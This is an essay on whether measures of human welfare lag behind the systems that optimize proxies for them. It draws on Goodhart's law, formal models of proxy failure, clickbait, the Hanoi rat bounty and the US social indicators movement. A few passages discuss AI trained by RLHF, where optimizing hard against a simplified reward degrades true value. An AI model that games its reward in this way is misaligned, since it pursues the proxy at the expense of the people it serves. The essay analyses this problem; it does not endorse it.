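# Does the measurement of human welfare lag behind the systems that optimize for it?

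## Welfare, proxies and what it means for a measure to lag

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to drive views, which rewarded whatever attracted clicks. YouTube later said it had learned in 2011 that a viewer might click through several misleadingly labelled videos before reaching the one they wanted. It then began to favour videos that viewers "actually watch, over those that they click on and then abandon," as it told video creators.

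Many institutions that are supposed to serve people cannot directly observe how well someone's life is going, so they rely on something they can observe. A government uses national income, an advertiser uses sales, and the developer of an AI assistant uses the ratings people give its answers. Sometimes they later replace these measures with better ones. The question is whether adequate measures of human welfare appear only after heavy reliance on a bad one has exposed its flaws, or whether better measures were usually already available but the people in charge didn't use them. Some people would reject both descriptions because they think what people choose and pay for was a good enough measure all along.

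### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. This is not the same as how good or useful the person is, or as welfare in the sense of state benefits. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, but most of their answers fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. This view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person without ever affecting how their life felt. The usual objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give its user any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

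Preference theorists can explain that refusal, since on their view a person's welfare consists in getting what the person wants. The view allows for differences in taste, and it suits economists because they can infer wants from choices, an inference they call "revealed preference". But people also want things out of ignorance, habit or compulsion. Many defenders therefore count only the preferences that someone would have if calm and well informed, which nobody can infer from a purchase record.

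Objective-list theorists think that certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship, health and achievement. The view explains why a contented life spent in total ignorance seems to lack something, but its defenders have to say who decides what belongs on the list.

Different theories of welfare call for different measures. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, has written about sometimes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. A hedonist would want to know how he felt while watching and the next morning. Short reports collected at random moments would be an adequate measure, and the hedonist would consider the evening good for him if the scores were high. An economist who takes choices at face value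 would need only the watch time, since Goodrow kept watching when he could have stopped. A more demanding preference theorist would ask him a day later whether he would choose the same evening again. An objective-list theorist would look at his hours of sleep and progress with the language, and would give little weight to his mood or his verdict. These four measures could easily disagree about the same evening.

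A measure of welfare can only be called adequate relative to a particular theory of welfare. This limits attempts to date the arrival of "better" measures but doesn't rule them out, because some measures are bad on every theory. One example is a measure that counts a click as a success when someone expects tennis highlights and gets a stranger talking in a bedroom. That person hasn't enjoyed the video, got what they wanted, or gained anything that belongs on a plausible list of what is good for people. Whether a replacement measure is good enough remains in dispute, because that depends on the theory.

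### Proxies, optimizers and pressure

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, lists several examples. Publication counts stand in for true and relevant research, test scores for knowledge and skills, and patient numbers for patients' health. For markets, Braganza lists income, profit and GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces) as proxies for wellbeing.

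An optimizer is any person, institution or program that chooses among options by their score on a measure. Examples include a finance minister who picks policies for their effect on growth and a program that picks the video with the longest predicted watch time. An optimizer need not understand the goal or care about it.

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection, or a change in people's behaviour, pushes the measure up. With selection, the options stay the same and the optimizer chooses among them more strictly. In the simple formal model in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a regulator admits only the options that score above some threshold on the proxy, and a higher threshold means more pressure. With a change in behaviour, people produce new options because they know what the optimizer rewards. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the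 Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* describes a possibly apocryphal Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual target with one enormous nail, because the planners had set the target in tons. The factory really made the nail and broke no rule. Weight may have been a sensible summary of a factory's output before people's jobs depended on it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for this trouble, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways of adding up the money in an economy, and each bank chose the total whose relationship with national income in money terms had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for part of that. But according to the first-person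 account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals the banks had chosen as targets. Bad luck in choosing does not easily explain this, because a total that had looked best partly by chance should have become about as unreliable as the others, not more so.

Goodhart presented what became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper as the first reference to it. The law originally held that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control things. By his own account, it was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

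Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, had a similar idea at about the same time, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors judged the police by this rate, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many unsolved burglaries. Campbell was drawing on a 1966 study of the police by Jerome Skolnick, who believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he confessed to.

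The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Its author, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, was following Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

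People treat the three as interchangeable, but they are different claims. Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship that stops holding, which can happen without anyone cheating. Hood and Piotrowska point out that he didn't use the word "gaming", which became popular in this field only in the early 2000s. Campbell had in mind people with a reason to distort the number. His law is a matter of degree, and it adds a harm missing from Goodhart's, which is that the activity itself gets worse along with the information about it. For example, padding a clearance rate lets a burglar out early, while a money-supply equation can fail without hurting anyone directly.

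Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is the shortest and by far the strongest. Read literally, it implies that every target is a bad measure, however weakly anyone pursues it, which is too strong. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compare cases from economics, neuroscience and ecology and observe that the failure is often only partial. The defensible form of the law is that a measure tends to track its goal less well once it serves as a target, though how much less well has to be established case by case.

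### Invention lag and adoption lag

Goodhart's law, in any of its forms, describes how a proxy becomes unreliable. It doesn't address how soon anyone notices, whether anyone has a better measure, or whether the people in charge would use it. The word "lag" covers all three questions, so it helps to separate two kinds of lag.

The invention lag is the time from a proxy's first use as a target until someone devises a usable better measure. The adoption lag is the time from then until the better measure governs decisions. Ignorance explains the invention lag, but the adoption lag needs some other explanation, such as cost, habit, or the interests of those who do well under the old proxy. *Goodhart's law* hints at one when it notes that authorities that have set a target often want to be seen to meet it, and so may not act when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the result.

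Telling the two lags apart in a real case requires four dates, plus the date when optimization for the proxy began. The years in the table come from an invented example in which a health ministry pays hospitals by the number of patients they treat.

| Event | What counts as evidence | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy comes under pressure | Money, rank or survival starts to depend on it | 1980: payment per patient begins |
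| Someone states the gap | A specific argument that this proxy can rise while the goal does not | 1978: a doctor warns that hospitals will favour quick, easy cases |
| Someone devises a usable alternative | Actual figures from real people, at a bearable cost | 1990: a trial asks patients about their health before and after treatment |
| Someone collects it routinely | The same method on a regular schedule | 2000: every hospital runs the survey |
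| It governs decisions | Decisions come out differently because of it | 2015: payment depends on the survey |

Here the invention lag is ten years and the adoption lag is twenty-five. The lack of a way to measure the right thing therefore explains less than a third of the time the ministry spent paying for the wrong one. The invention lag can also be zero or negative if a usable alternative already existed when the pressure began.

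Almost any measure had early critics, so the date of the first warning should be kept separate from the date of a usable alternative. A call for "a broader index" is not yet a measure. Publication should also be kept separate from adoption, the last row. A figure that appears in an annual report but changes no budget has not been adopted.

Braganza notes that the harm from chasing a proxy can stay hidden as long as the proxy remains the main tool for judging how the system is doing. If so, the known failures are mostly ones where a second measure, perhaps a crude one, revealed them. This selection bias would make alternative measures look more available in the historical record than they typically are.

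### Where the three views part

There are three views about what the dates should show. Those who think a proxy must fail before a better measure can be developed expect pressure on the proxy and visible damage to precede any usable alternative, so that most of the delay is invention lag. Those who think better measures existed but went unadopted expect the alternative to date from before the damage or very soon after, followed by a long adoption lag. Those who trust choices and prices expect no real lag, because the supposed alternatives should do no better than the proxy once they are used to make decisions.

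The first two views disagree about the order of events, which is the question the dates can do most to settle. The answer will not always be clear, because a half-developed measure that predates the failure partly supports both views.

Whether the replacements are adequate is a harder question, and dates alone cannot settle it. This is partly because theories of welfare conflict, and partly because an unused measure nearly always looks better than a used one. Braganza observes that alternative measures escape corruption as long as they play only a minor role in competition. Campbell's example was Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards but widely trusted the lightly guarded census. Votes had long determined who got jobs and money, while the census had determined very little until shortly before Campbell wrote. The good reputation of a measure that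 isn't used to make decisions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in the proxy's place, and defenders of prices can fairly raise this objection.

The last disagreement is over whether any of this history applies to AI. Developers train AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate as better, and a rating is a proxy like any other. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them especially critical for AI. If training exposes a measure's flaws in weeks, while devising and adopting a better one still takes years, then past lags understate the problem. But a developer can change what a program optimizes without waiting for a parliament or a statistical office. YouTube switched to ranking by watch time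 about a year after it noticed the trouble with clicks. It had a commercial reason to hurry, though, because more watching also meant more revenue, and a measure that is better for users will not always be more profitable.

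## The view that proxies must fail before better measures appear

People who hold that failure has to come first can accept that YouTube acted quickly once it saw the trouble with clicks, but they would say it could hardly have acted sooner. Creators had little reason to mislabel videos until clicks brought them an audience, and before then a click was decent evidence that someone wanted to watch. On this view, the cases that prove a proxy wrong are rare or absent until someone optimizes for it, and few people will pay to look for a gap between the proxy and its target that doesn't affect their decisions. They conclude that some delay is unavoidable before anyone devises a better measure.

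### Why weak selection hides the gap

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error that is independent of the goal. Suppose a city council wants to fund the youth programme that most improves its participants' lives, but has only a score for each programme. If the benefit and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score is a fairly good guide. Its correlation with the benefit is about 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

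If the council picks the top scorer out of 10, the winner will score about 2.2 on average. Benefit and error vary by the same amount, so each makes up half of a high score on average, and the expected benefit is only 1.1. With 1,000 to choose from, the winner scores about 4.6 and the expected benefit is 2.3. The expected benefit and the gap between score and benefit both roughly double, so the council still does better by choosing from the larger pool. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect "regressional Goodhart". They think it is unavoidable because anyone who selects on an inexact measure selects partly for its errors.

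A perfect measure would have found a programme worth about 1.5 among the 10 and one worth about 3.2 among the 1,000, gains of about 0.45 and 0.95 over the crude score. If developing the perfect measure cost the equivalent of 0.7, a sensible council with 10 programmes would keep using the crude score, even if it knew exactly how crude the score was.

The small competition also gives the council little chance to discover how weakly the score tracks benefit among the top programmes. In the top 1% by score, the correlation between score and benefit is only about 0.3, because all the scores are high and much of the difference between them is error. A council that has only ever seen 10 programmes has no such group to examine. Stronger selection on the score increases both the evidence against the proxy and the reason to replace it, which is why the invention lag can look unavoidable.

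### When more pressure does harm

Pressure never lowers the benefit in this example, because very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve. John and colleagues suggest that complex systems may produce extreme values more often, and they cite work that links such "heavy tails" to proxy failure. If the errors instead followed a Cauchy distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle, about one error in 30 would add more than 10 points to the score. The top scorer out of 1,000 would then usually score in the hundreds or higher, and almost all of that would be error.

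| Programmes to choose from | Benefit if the council could select on benefit itself | Benefit of the top scorer, bell-curve errors | Benefit of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | less than 0.01 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the council would do better to choose from 10 programmes than from 1,000. Choosing from 1,000 wastes effort, but it leaves the members about as well off as choosing at random would.

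Pressure can do more harm than that when raising the proxy uses up something the goal also needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth restates and criticizes their results in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as the amount of happiness and the amount of beauty. People value all the features, but the proxy counts only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and increasing any feature takes more of a limited resource. As the optimizer approaches the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resource to increase a feature the proxy counts, which would raise the score.

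Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose sum is the true value. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, which means each further unit of either feature takes twice the resources of the one before. Suppose both start at 3, for a total of 6, and an optimizer pursues happiness alone. If it uses up the spare resources first, happiness rises to about 3.6 while beauty stays at 3, and the total of 6.6 is almost the best possible. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, until happiness is at 4.25 and beauty is at 0, for a total of 4.25. Anyone who checked halfway through would have found the proxy working almost perfectly. Neth notes that researchers have seen similar curves when they train AI models hard against a simplified reward.

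Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also make the stronger claim that pressure on the proxy can push true value below any given level. For this they need a condition they call Compactness. For any level of value, the states that reach it and are feasible with the available resources must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lowest levels. This means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or dropping below that level. Some feature omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough.

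Neth objects that pursuing a proxy single-mindedly may not leave people worse off. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4, pursuing only happiness raises the total to 4.25. The compactness condition also excludes any scale of value that has a floor, although proxies can surely fail in a world where things can get only so bad. Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", is easier to satisfy in ordinary cases. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. A university department that rewards the number of papers probably meets this condition, since no quantity of worthless papers would make up for the loss of all significant ones. Where the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing, though it may bring any amount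 of improvement first.

These models cover only selection among fixed options, but creators on a content platform make new ones to suit the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and ignore anything that would leave them worse off than not watching. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept.

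If tricks take no effort, creators competing for the top place add them until users are barely willing to watch and gain nothing from the platform. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and users would get plain content. When users are all alike and plain content is worth something to them, engagement ranking therefore leaves them worse off than random recommendation. This remains true when tricks take some effort, as long as they raise engagement with less effort than quality does. But if there are two kinds of user who differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can be better for users overall.

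A platform might miss the problem because, in the model, a creator who uses more tricks also has to offer more quality to keep people watching. Tricks and quality therefore tend to rise together, and Immorlica and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twitter data. An analyst who checked would probably find that the most engaging posts were better than average, and might conclude that engagement was a sound measure.

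### The proxy treadmill and its critics

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Live rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps because hunters had released them to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

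John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever people gain or lose by their score and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. They expect more of these shortcuts in more complex systems, though they admit that nobody has tested this rigorously. Shortcuts also often take less work than doing the job properly. Random variation followed by selection will lead to the same shortcuts in time, even if nobody intends to cheat.

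Hanoi is better evidence for the invention lag than the youth programmes are. The council could in principle have studied its highest scorers before relying on them. But designers base a proxy on situations they have seen, and a reward leads people to create new ones. A survey of Hanoi's rats before the bounty could not have counted the tailless ones, because it was the bounty that led people to create them.

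Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that nobody can fake them, and others inflate but remain informative. It also helps if the regulator is under pressure. A company that rewards its sales staff for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to fix the measure. John and colleagues expect failure to last longest and go furthest in institutions that face few such constraints.

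Where the pressure does make a proxy fail, John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill". People find an easy way to raise the score, the regulator demands a higher score or adds a new criterion, and people then look for an easy way to meet that. As grades become less meaningful, for instance, selectors begin to ask about extracurricular activities. If this is the usual pattern, new measures do come after failures, but none of them stays adequate for long. They don't conclude that the effort is wasted, because medicines became much safer during the twentieth century even though drug companies repeatedly found ways round regulation.

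*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom dispute this account. Burns attributes proxy failure to conflicting goals. Rat tails might have worked well enough as a measure if the residents of Hanoi had cared as much as the officials did about reducing the number of rats, so aligning people's goals may fix a failing proxy without a new measure. Fernández-Dols attributes the failure to the goal itself, because something as abstract as justice has no single correct measure and a society can keep up the illusion of achieving it for centuries. If the same is true of welfare, a proxy could fail for a very long time before anyone tried to replace it.

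Kapeller and colleagues point out that many proxies are bad from the start, before anyone games them. Academic publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40%, partly because researchers write and review articles for nothing, so profit is a poor measure of how well a publisher serves science. Somebody could notice such a flaw at the start, which weakens the claim that a proxy must fail before a better measure appears.

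Other commentaries question the treadmill. Harris argues that it depends on relative speeds, so a signal can stay reliable if it is slow to become easier to produce and the people who rely on it are quick to abandon inflated signals. Browning and Veit think that researchers can get off the treadmill by choosing a few measures that capture different parts of the goal. Bartlett objects that selection can remove bad proxies or reward good ones that already exist, but cannot create new ones. If so, a failure can remove an old measure but doesn't supply its replacement.

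### Whether better measures have to wait for failure

The models give good reason to expect proxies to fail under enough pressure, but they don't show that nobody could have devised a better measure beforehand. In some ways they suggest that someone could have, because anyone who can name a feature the proxy omits, and can see that it competes for resources with what the proxy measures, can predict what will suffer. The clickbait result needs only a few assumptions, chiefly that tricks raise engagement, cost less to produce than quality and annoy users. Immorlica and colleagues published it long after clickbait was a familiar nuisance, so it doesn't prove that anyone would have worked this out in time, but it does show that the reasoning doesn't require having seen the failure.

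Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of an AI system begins to do harm. This supports the failure-first view on timing. But they also argue that training never fully achieves the objective developers set, and that the objective never fully captures what developers want. People can therefore know before any failure that a measure is incomplete, and start work on a better one, without knowing when optimizing for it will begin to do harm.

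How much people can foresee depends on the kind of failure. Regressional failure is predictable from the size of the error. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure "extremal" when the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit, which its maker could tell buyers in advance. In "causal" failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. A physicist could foresee that too. "Adversarial" failure comes from other people pursuing their own ends, and John and colleagues regard it as a special case of the causal kind. Its details are the hardest to predict, although it would have been easy in Hanoi to ask how else people might get rats' tails.

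Pilots can reveal some of what theory misses. The council could take the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 past programmes and study their members closely. This would imitate strong selection before anyone's funding depends on the score. It would expose ordinary errors and heavy tails but not cheating, because people have no reason to fake a score that brings no reward. To expose cheating, a pilot has to pay real money for long enough that people learn the shortcuts. A six-month trial of the rat bounty in one district, for example, might have turned up the first tailless rats.

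A defender of the failure-first view could reply that a pilot that goes wrong is a small failure. But if any evidence against a proxy counts as a failure, the view becomes true almost by definition, and it no longer implies that a whole city has to suffer before anyone can improve the measure.

People can also learn from other people's failures. Economists have long asked why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance, and John and colleagues answer that firms do so because of the risk of proxy failure. Some firms may have learned this from their own mistakes, but a new firm can copy the practice without repeating them. Sometimes the people who built a measure have warned about it, as Simon Kuznets did when he cautioned against inferring welfare from the national income figures he was compiling.

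Still, knowing that a proxy leaves out beauty doesn't provide a way to measure it, and here the case for a long invention lag is more convincing. Browning and Veit give an example from animal welfare science, which began in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Many scientists then thought it unscientific to talk about animals' feelings, so the new field relied on physical signs of stress, such as hormone levels. Reducing stress became the aim, and pleasant experiences received serious attention only much later. Browning and Veit blame the early commitment to stress measures for part of this delay. But stress had seemed a valid measure because scientists defined welfare as how well an animal was coping. To see what was missing, they also needed a different idea of welfare, and they couldn't get that just from seeing a measure fail.

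Failure also teaches people little if it stays hidden, and Braganza noted that it can stay hidden while people judge results mainly by the proxy. Neth considers a cautious policy of optimizing a proxy, stopping when things get worse, building a better proxy and starting again. The policy works only if someone can tell whether things are getting better or worse, which is difficult when harm arrives late or has several possible causes. In Hanoi, people could look at the rats themselves, so a crude second measure was available before anyone recognized the failure.

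Recognizing that a proxy has failed may not lead to change either. Princeton University knew that its grades had inflated and tried to hold them down. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up.

Failure most plausibly helps by giving people a reason to spend money on a better measure. If money is the main obstacle, usable alternatives should appear soon after the losses become large, and people who expect the pressure to rise need not wait for the losses. A council that planned to go from 10 programmes to 1,000 could pay 0.7 for the perfect measure before it expanded, since the measure would soon be worth 0.95.

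## The view that better measures existed and were not adopted

People who blame slow adoption think the city council would often keep its old score even if it were given its perfect measure for free, and even after critics had explained the old score's flaws. If ignorance or the cost of research had been the obstacle, the council would switch at once. But officials care about more than how well a measure tracks its goal, and a bad proxy can suit them in every other way.

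### Why institutions keep a proxy they know is bad

An old measure often takes little extra work because its data are already collected for another purpose. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) gives an example from seventeenth-century England, where customs law made ships unload in daylight so that inspectors could see the cargo. This produced trade figures, which were almost the only economic statistics available, so writers came to treat the balance of trade as a measure of the whole economy's health.

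Modern governments also get many of their figures as by-products of administration. Wilbur Cohen, a senior US federal official, complained that the government knew how many people received public assistance but very little about those who managed without it (quoted in Knezo, 1973, *Social Indicators*, a review for the US Congress). He added that it knew how many doctors there were but not how much illness they cured. To find out, the government would have had to pay for surveys of people it otherwise had no contact with.

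A measure also becomes more useful as more people use it. A minister can compare this year's national income with last year's or with another country's. A country that switches to a new measure first loses those comparisons, much as Princeton lost out when it alone held down grades. The French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières argued that people have to agree on which things to treat as equivalent before they can count them. For example, the 1930 US census had no clear rule on whether someone who worked occasionally was unemployed. Once laws and benefits depend on a definition, changing it means renegotiating it with everyone who relies on it.

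National income also has the advantage of a common unit, money. The philosopher Alex Michalos tried to do without one when he compared the quality of life in Canada and the United States from 1964 to 1974. On each of more than 135 indicators, a country got one point for every year its figure was better than the other's and another for every year its figure improved. Canada won 884 points to 775. But an indicator of recreation counted as much as an indicator of health, and nobody had a principled way to set other weights.

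Impersonal numbers also protect the people who use them. Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance." Members of a close-knit group can rely on private knowledge and each other's judgement, but officials who answer to strangers need explicit rules. In *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy interview, Porter links such rules to democracy, because under a strict rule nobody gets special treatment.

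An official who uses a formula to refuse a hospital money can show that the same formula applied to every hospital. Without a formula, an official who refuses because the patients seemed no better off has to defend a personal judgement, even if it was sound. The formula protects officials because it is fixed and public, so a known flaw in the measure does little to weaken that protection. Replacing the measure is riskier, because someone has to choose the new one and hospitals that lose out will distrust the choice.

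Porter sums up his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) as arguing that effective quantification always involves administration, and therefore power, as well as discovery. Massachusetts set up a Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869, and its first directors wanted to show how badly workers lived and whose interests kept them that way. Property owners accused them of forcing facts to fit a theory. The accusation had some merit, since the directors lacked the methods to prove what they set out to prove. But the governor replaced them only after the Labor Reform party collapsed. Their successor, Carroll Wright, presented himself as a neutral technician and argued publicly that the facts would prevent labour agitation. Cobb and Rixford believe his approach influenced American social statistics from then on.

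A century later, the sociologists Eleanor Sheldon and Kenneth Land expected federal agencies to produce only objective figures tied to their own programmes, and to have little interest in politically sensitive measures or in people's own reports of their lives. Companies can have a more direct reason to resist a better measure, because it may cost them revenue. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reports that Facebook surveys users about what they find meaningful, and that the company estimated that related changes to its video product cut time spent on the site by about 5%.

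### The social indicators movement

In the early 1960s, NASA sponsored a project on how the space programme was affecting American society. The researchers found almost no adequate data or methods for this, as Noll (2004) recounts in *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*. Their book *Social Indicators* (1966), edited by Raymond Bauer, called for far more statistics on the state of society and a regular social report based on them.

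One contributor, Albert Biderman, had searched two standard volumes of federal statistics for figures matching 81 national goals that a presidential commission set in 1960. He found them for 59% of the goals. All nine goals for economic growth, all ten for health and all five for education had figures, but only 3 of the 13 for the arts, science and technology did. Some of the figures were also poor. Cohen complained that practically none of the education statistics measured what students had learned.

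The reformers envied economists, whose influence had grown with the apparent success of the 1964 tax cut. From 1967 Senator Walter Mondale and others proposed a Council of Social Advisers, modelled on the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Their bill would also have required the president to report each year on the nation's social condition, including health, education, personal security and alienation. The Senate passed the bill in 1970 and 1972, but the House took no action.

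President Johnson had meanwhile ordered the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop indicators. The department created a new post for the economist Mancur Olson and set up an advisory panel of social scientists, as Resources' *Beyond GNP* reported at the time. Olson required a social indicator to be "a direct measure of welfare", so that people were better off if it moved in the right direction and nothing else changed. The group's *Toward a Social Report* appeared on the administration's last day in January 1969, and Time's *Social Policy* described it as a "farewell gift" to President Nixon. The report offered only a preliminary account of what data and research the government would need.

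The federal government then published three volumes of social indicators, in 1974, 1977 and 1981. According to Cobb and Rixford, political pressure within the Nixon administration turned them into neutral chart books without interpretation. When Nathan Caplan and Eugenia Barton surveyed 270 senior federal officials about the first volume in 1975, only 22% were at all aware of it and no more than 4% had used it in their work. Yet over a third had used social indicators from other sources in policy work. Many were evidently willing to use such data, but the official volume contained little they couldn't get elsewhere.

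Some of the resistance came from researchers. Sheldon, president of the Social Science Research Council from 1972 to 1979, opposed Mondale's council and thought even an annual report premature. She argued that social goals were more ambiguous than economic ones and that social scientists understood the problems less well, so they should first gather data and do basic research. The movement was effectively over in the United States by the early 1980s. Innes (1989) notes in *Disappointments and Legacies of Social Indicators* that the Research Council had closed its social indicators centre and that many observers considered the movement a failure.

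Cobb and Rixford list seven explanations that others have given for the decline. Three are economic worries, a turn towards conservatism and distrust of government, and fading confidence in the economic models that the reformers had hoped to imitate. The other four are that the indicators were of limited use to policymakers and lacked a theory, a common unit and an agreed way to tell good trends from bad. Cobb had helped to develop an alternative to gross national product, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate these defects.

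Parts of the programme survived. The FBI's crime index covered only crimes that reached police records, so it could rise because more victims came forward. Researchers who surveyed people about whether they had been victims found at least twice as much crime, and the federal government still runs such a survey alongside the police figures. The movement also encouraged surveys of how satisfied people are with their lives. Britain later used these in its national wellbeing programme, which David Cameron announced as prime minister in 2010.

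Britain, France and the Netherlands also established regular social reports in the 1970s. To explain why reporting lasted better in Europe than in the United States, Cobb and Rixford point to active welfare states and innovative statistical agencies. European officials had access to much the same research as American ones, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. This supports the view that better measures existed and were not adopted, at least for data collection, though a regular report need not change any decisions.

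### Dating the two lags

The dates below are for a measure of how Americans' lives are going overall, where the proxy is economic performance.

| Event | United States |
|---|---|
| The proxy comes under pressure | 1946: the government takes on responsibility for employment and creates the Council of Economic Advisers |
| Someone states the gap | 1934: Kuznets warns against inferring welfare from national income |
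| Someone devises a usable alternative | Early 1970s at the latest: national surveys of satisfaction with life |
| Someone collects it routinely | 1972: a recurring national survey begins to ask people how happy they are |
| It governs decisions | Not yet |

On these dates, the invention lag was about 25 years, and the adoption lag has lasted more than 50. But these figures depend on what counts as a usable measure. If it needs an agreed way of combining health, safety and satisfaction, then arguably nobody has invented one yet, and the whole delay is invention lag.

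*Life satisfaction and sustainability* (2021) takes the opposite view, that the tools are ready but statistical agencies and policymakers have largely failed to agree on a broader measure. Having many alternatives can make agreement harder. *Build Back Worse* (2023) describes a "vast array" of wellbeing metrics. If critics each want a different replacement, the old measure can survive even if nobody defends it.

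### Hindsight and the early critics

The adoption view relies heavily on people who saw the problem early, and such people are easy to find in hindsight. Suppose 100 critics each propose a different replacement for a statistic, and each has a 5% chance of being right. About five will be right, and the chance that at least one will be is over 99%. A historian can then name a critic who was right but ignored, even though the authorities had 100 proposals and no way to tell which were good.

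Noll suggests that the Italian statistician Alfredo Niceforo may count as the originator of comprehensive welfare measurement, because he tried to find numerical signs of civilization and progress in a 1921 book. But Noll could recognize him as a forerunner only because the field later developed in that direction. Other early work gives less support to the view that better measures existed and were not adopted. In the 1830s the temperance campaigner Samuel Chipman collected figures on drink from jails and poorhouses by asking the staff which inmates were "intemperate". Cobb and Rixford point out that the label reflected the staff's disapproval more than how much the inmates drank.

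A fairer test is to take a list of proposals made before anyone knew the outcome and trace what happened to each one. Knezo reprinted such a list, by Bertram Gross and Michael Springer. Some of their suggestions are now routine, including surveys of crime victims and regular publication of the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. The suggestions closest to welfare were much vaguer. For health, Gross and Springer could specify better mortality surveys, but they asked only for more research on "positive measures of health and vitality." They also wanted research on how many Americans were losing their sense of belonging. Early critics could often say exactly how to count something better, but they mostly proposed further research on how to measure how well people's lives were going.

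Knezo, also writing without hindsight, concluded in February 1973 that social scientists had not yet developed any precise indicators relevant to policy, and that they were unlikely to develop valid ones without many years of research. Her conclusion is strong evidence against the claim that a complete replacement was ready in the 1960s.

However, the standard she reported was very strict. Sheldon and Land wanted indicators used for policy to be based on agreed social goals and a sound account of causes, and to point towards a remedy. National income would have failed that test as a measure of welfare, but nobody required it to pass because it was already in use. If new measures must meet a much stricter standard than familiar ones, what looks like a delay in inventing better measures may partly be reluctance to adopt them.

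### Whether to pay for research or change who decides

The two views imply different remedies. A government should pay for research if nobody knows how to measure welfare. But if officials are ignoring a usable measure, more research will not be enough, and someone with authority has to make budgets, promotions or approvals depend on that measure.

The United States came closer to trying the first remedy. The National Science Foundation expected to award almost $5 million for research on social indicators in fiscal year 1973, but Mondale's council was never created. Survey methods improved, but federal priorities changed little. The adoption view predicts this outcome, although inflation and unemployment might have ended the movement anyway.

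It is also unclear whether the council would have changed much, since its main power was to inform the president. Peter Henriot, a critic of the movement, observed that political pressure had decided where Chicago built its public housing, and that no amount of information about social costs was likely to have changed this. *Subjective Social Indicators*, a conference paper, similarly concludes that surveys of people's own experience can help a government that wants to respond but cannot restrain an unresponsive one.

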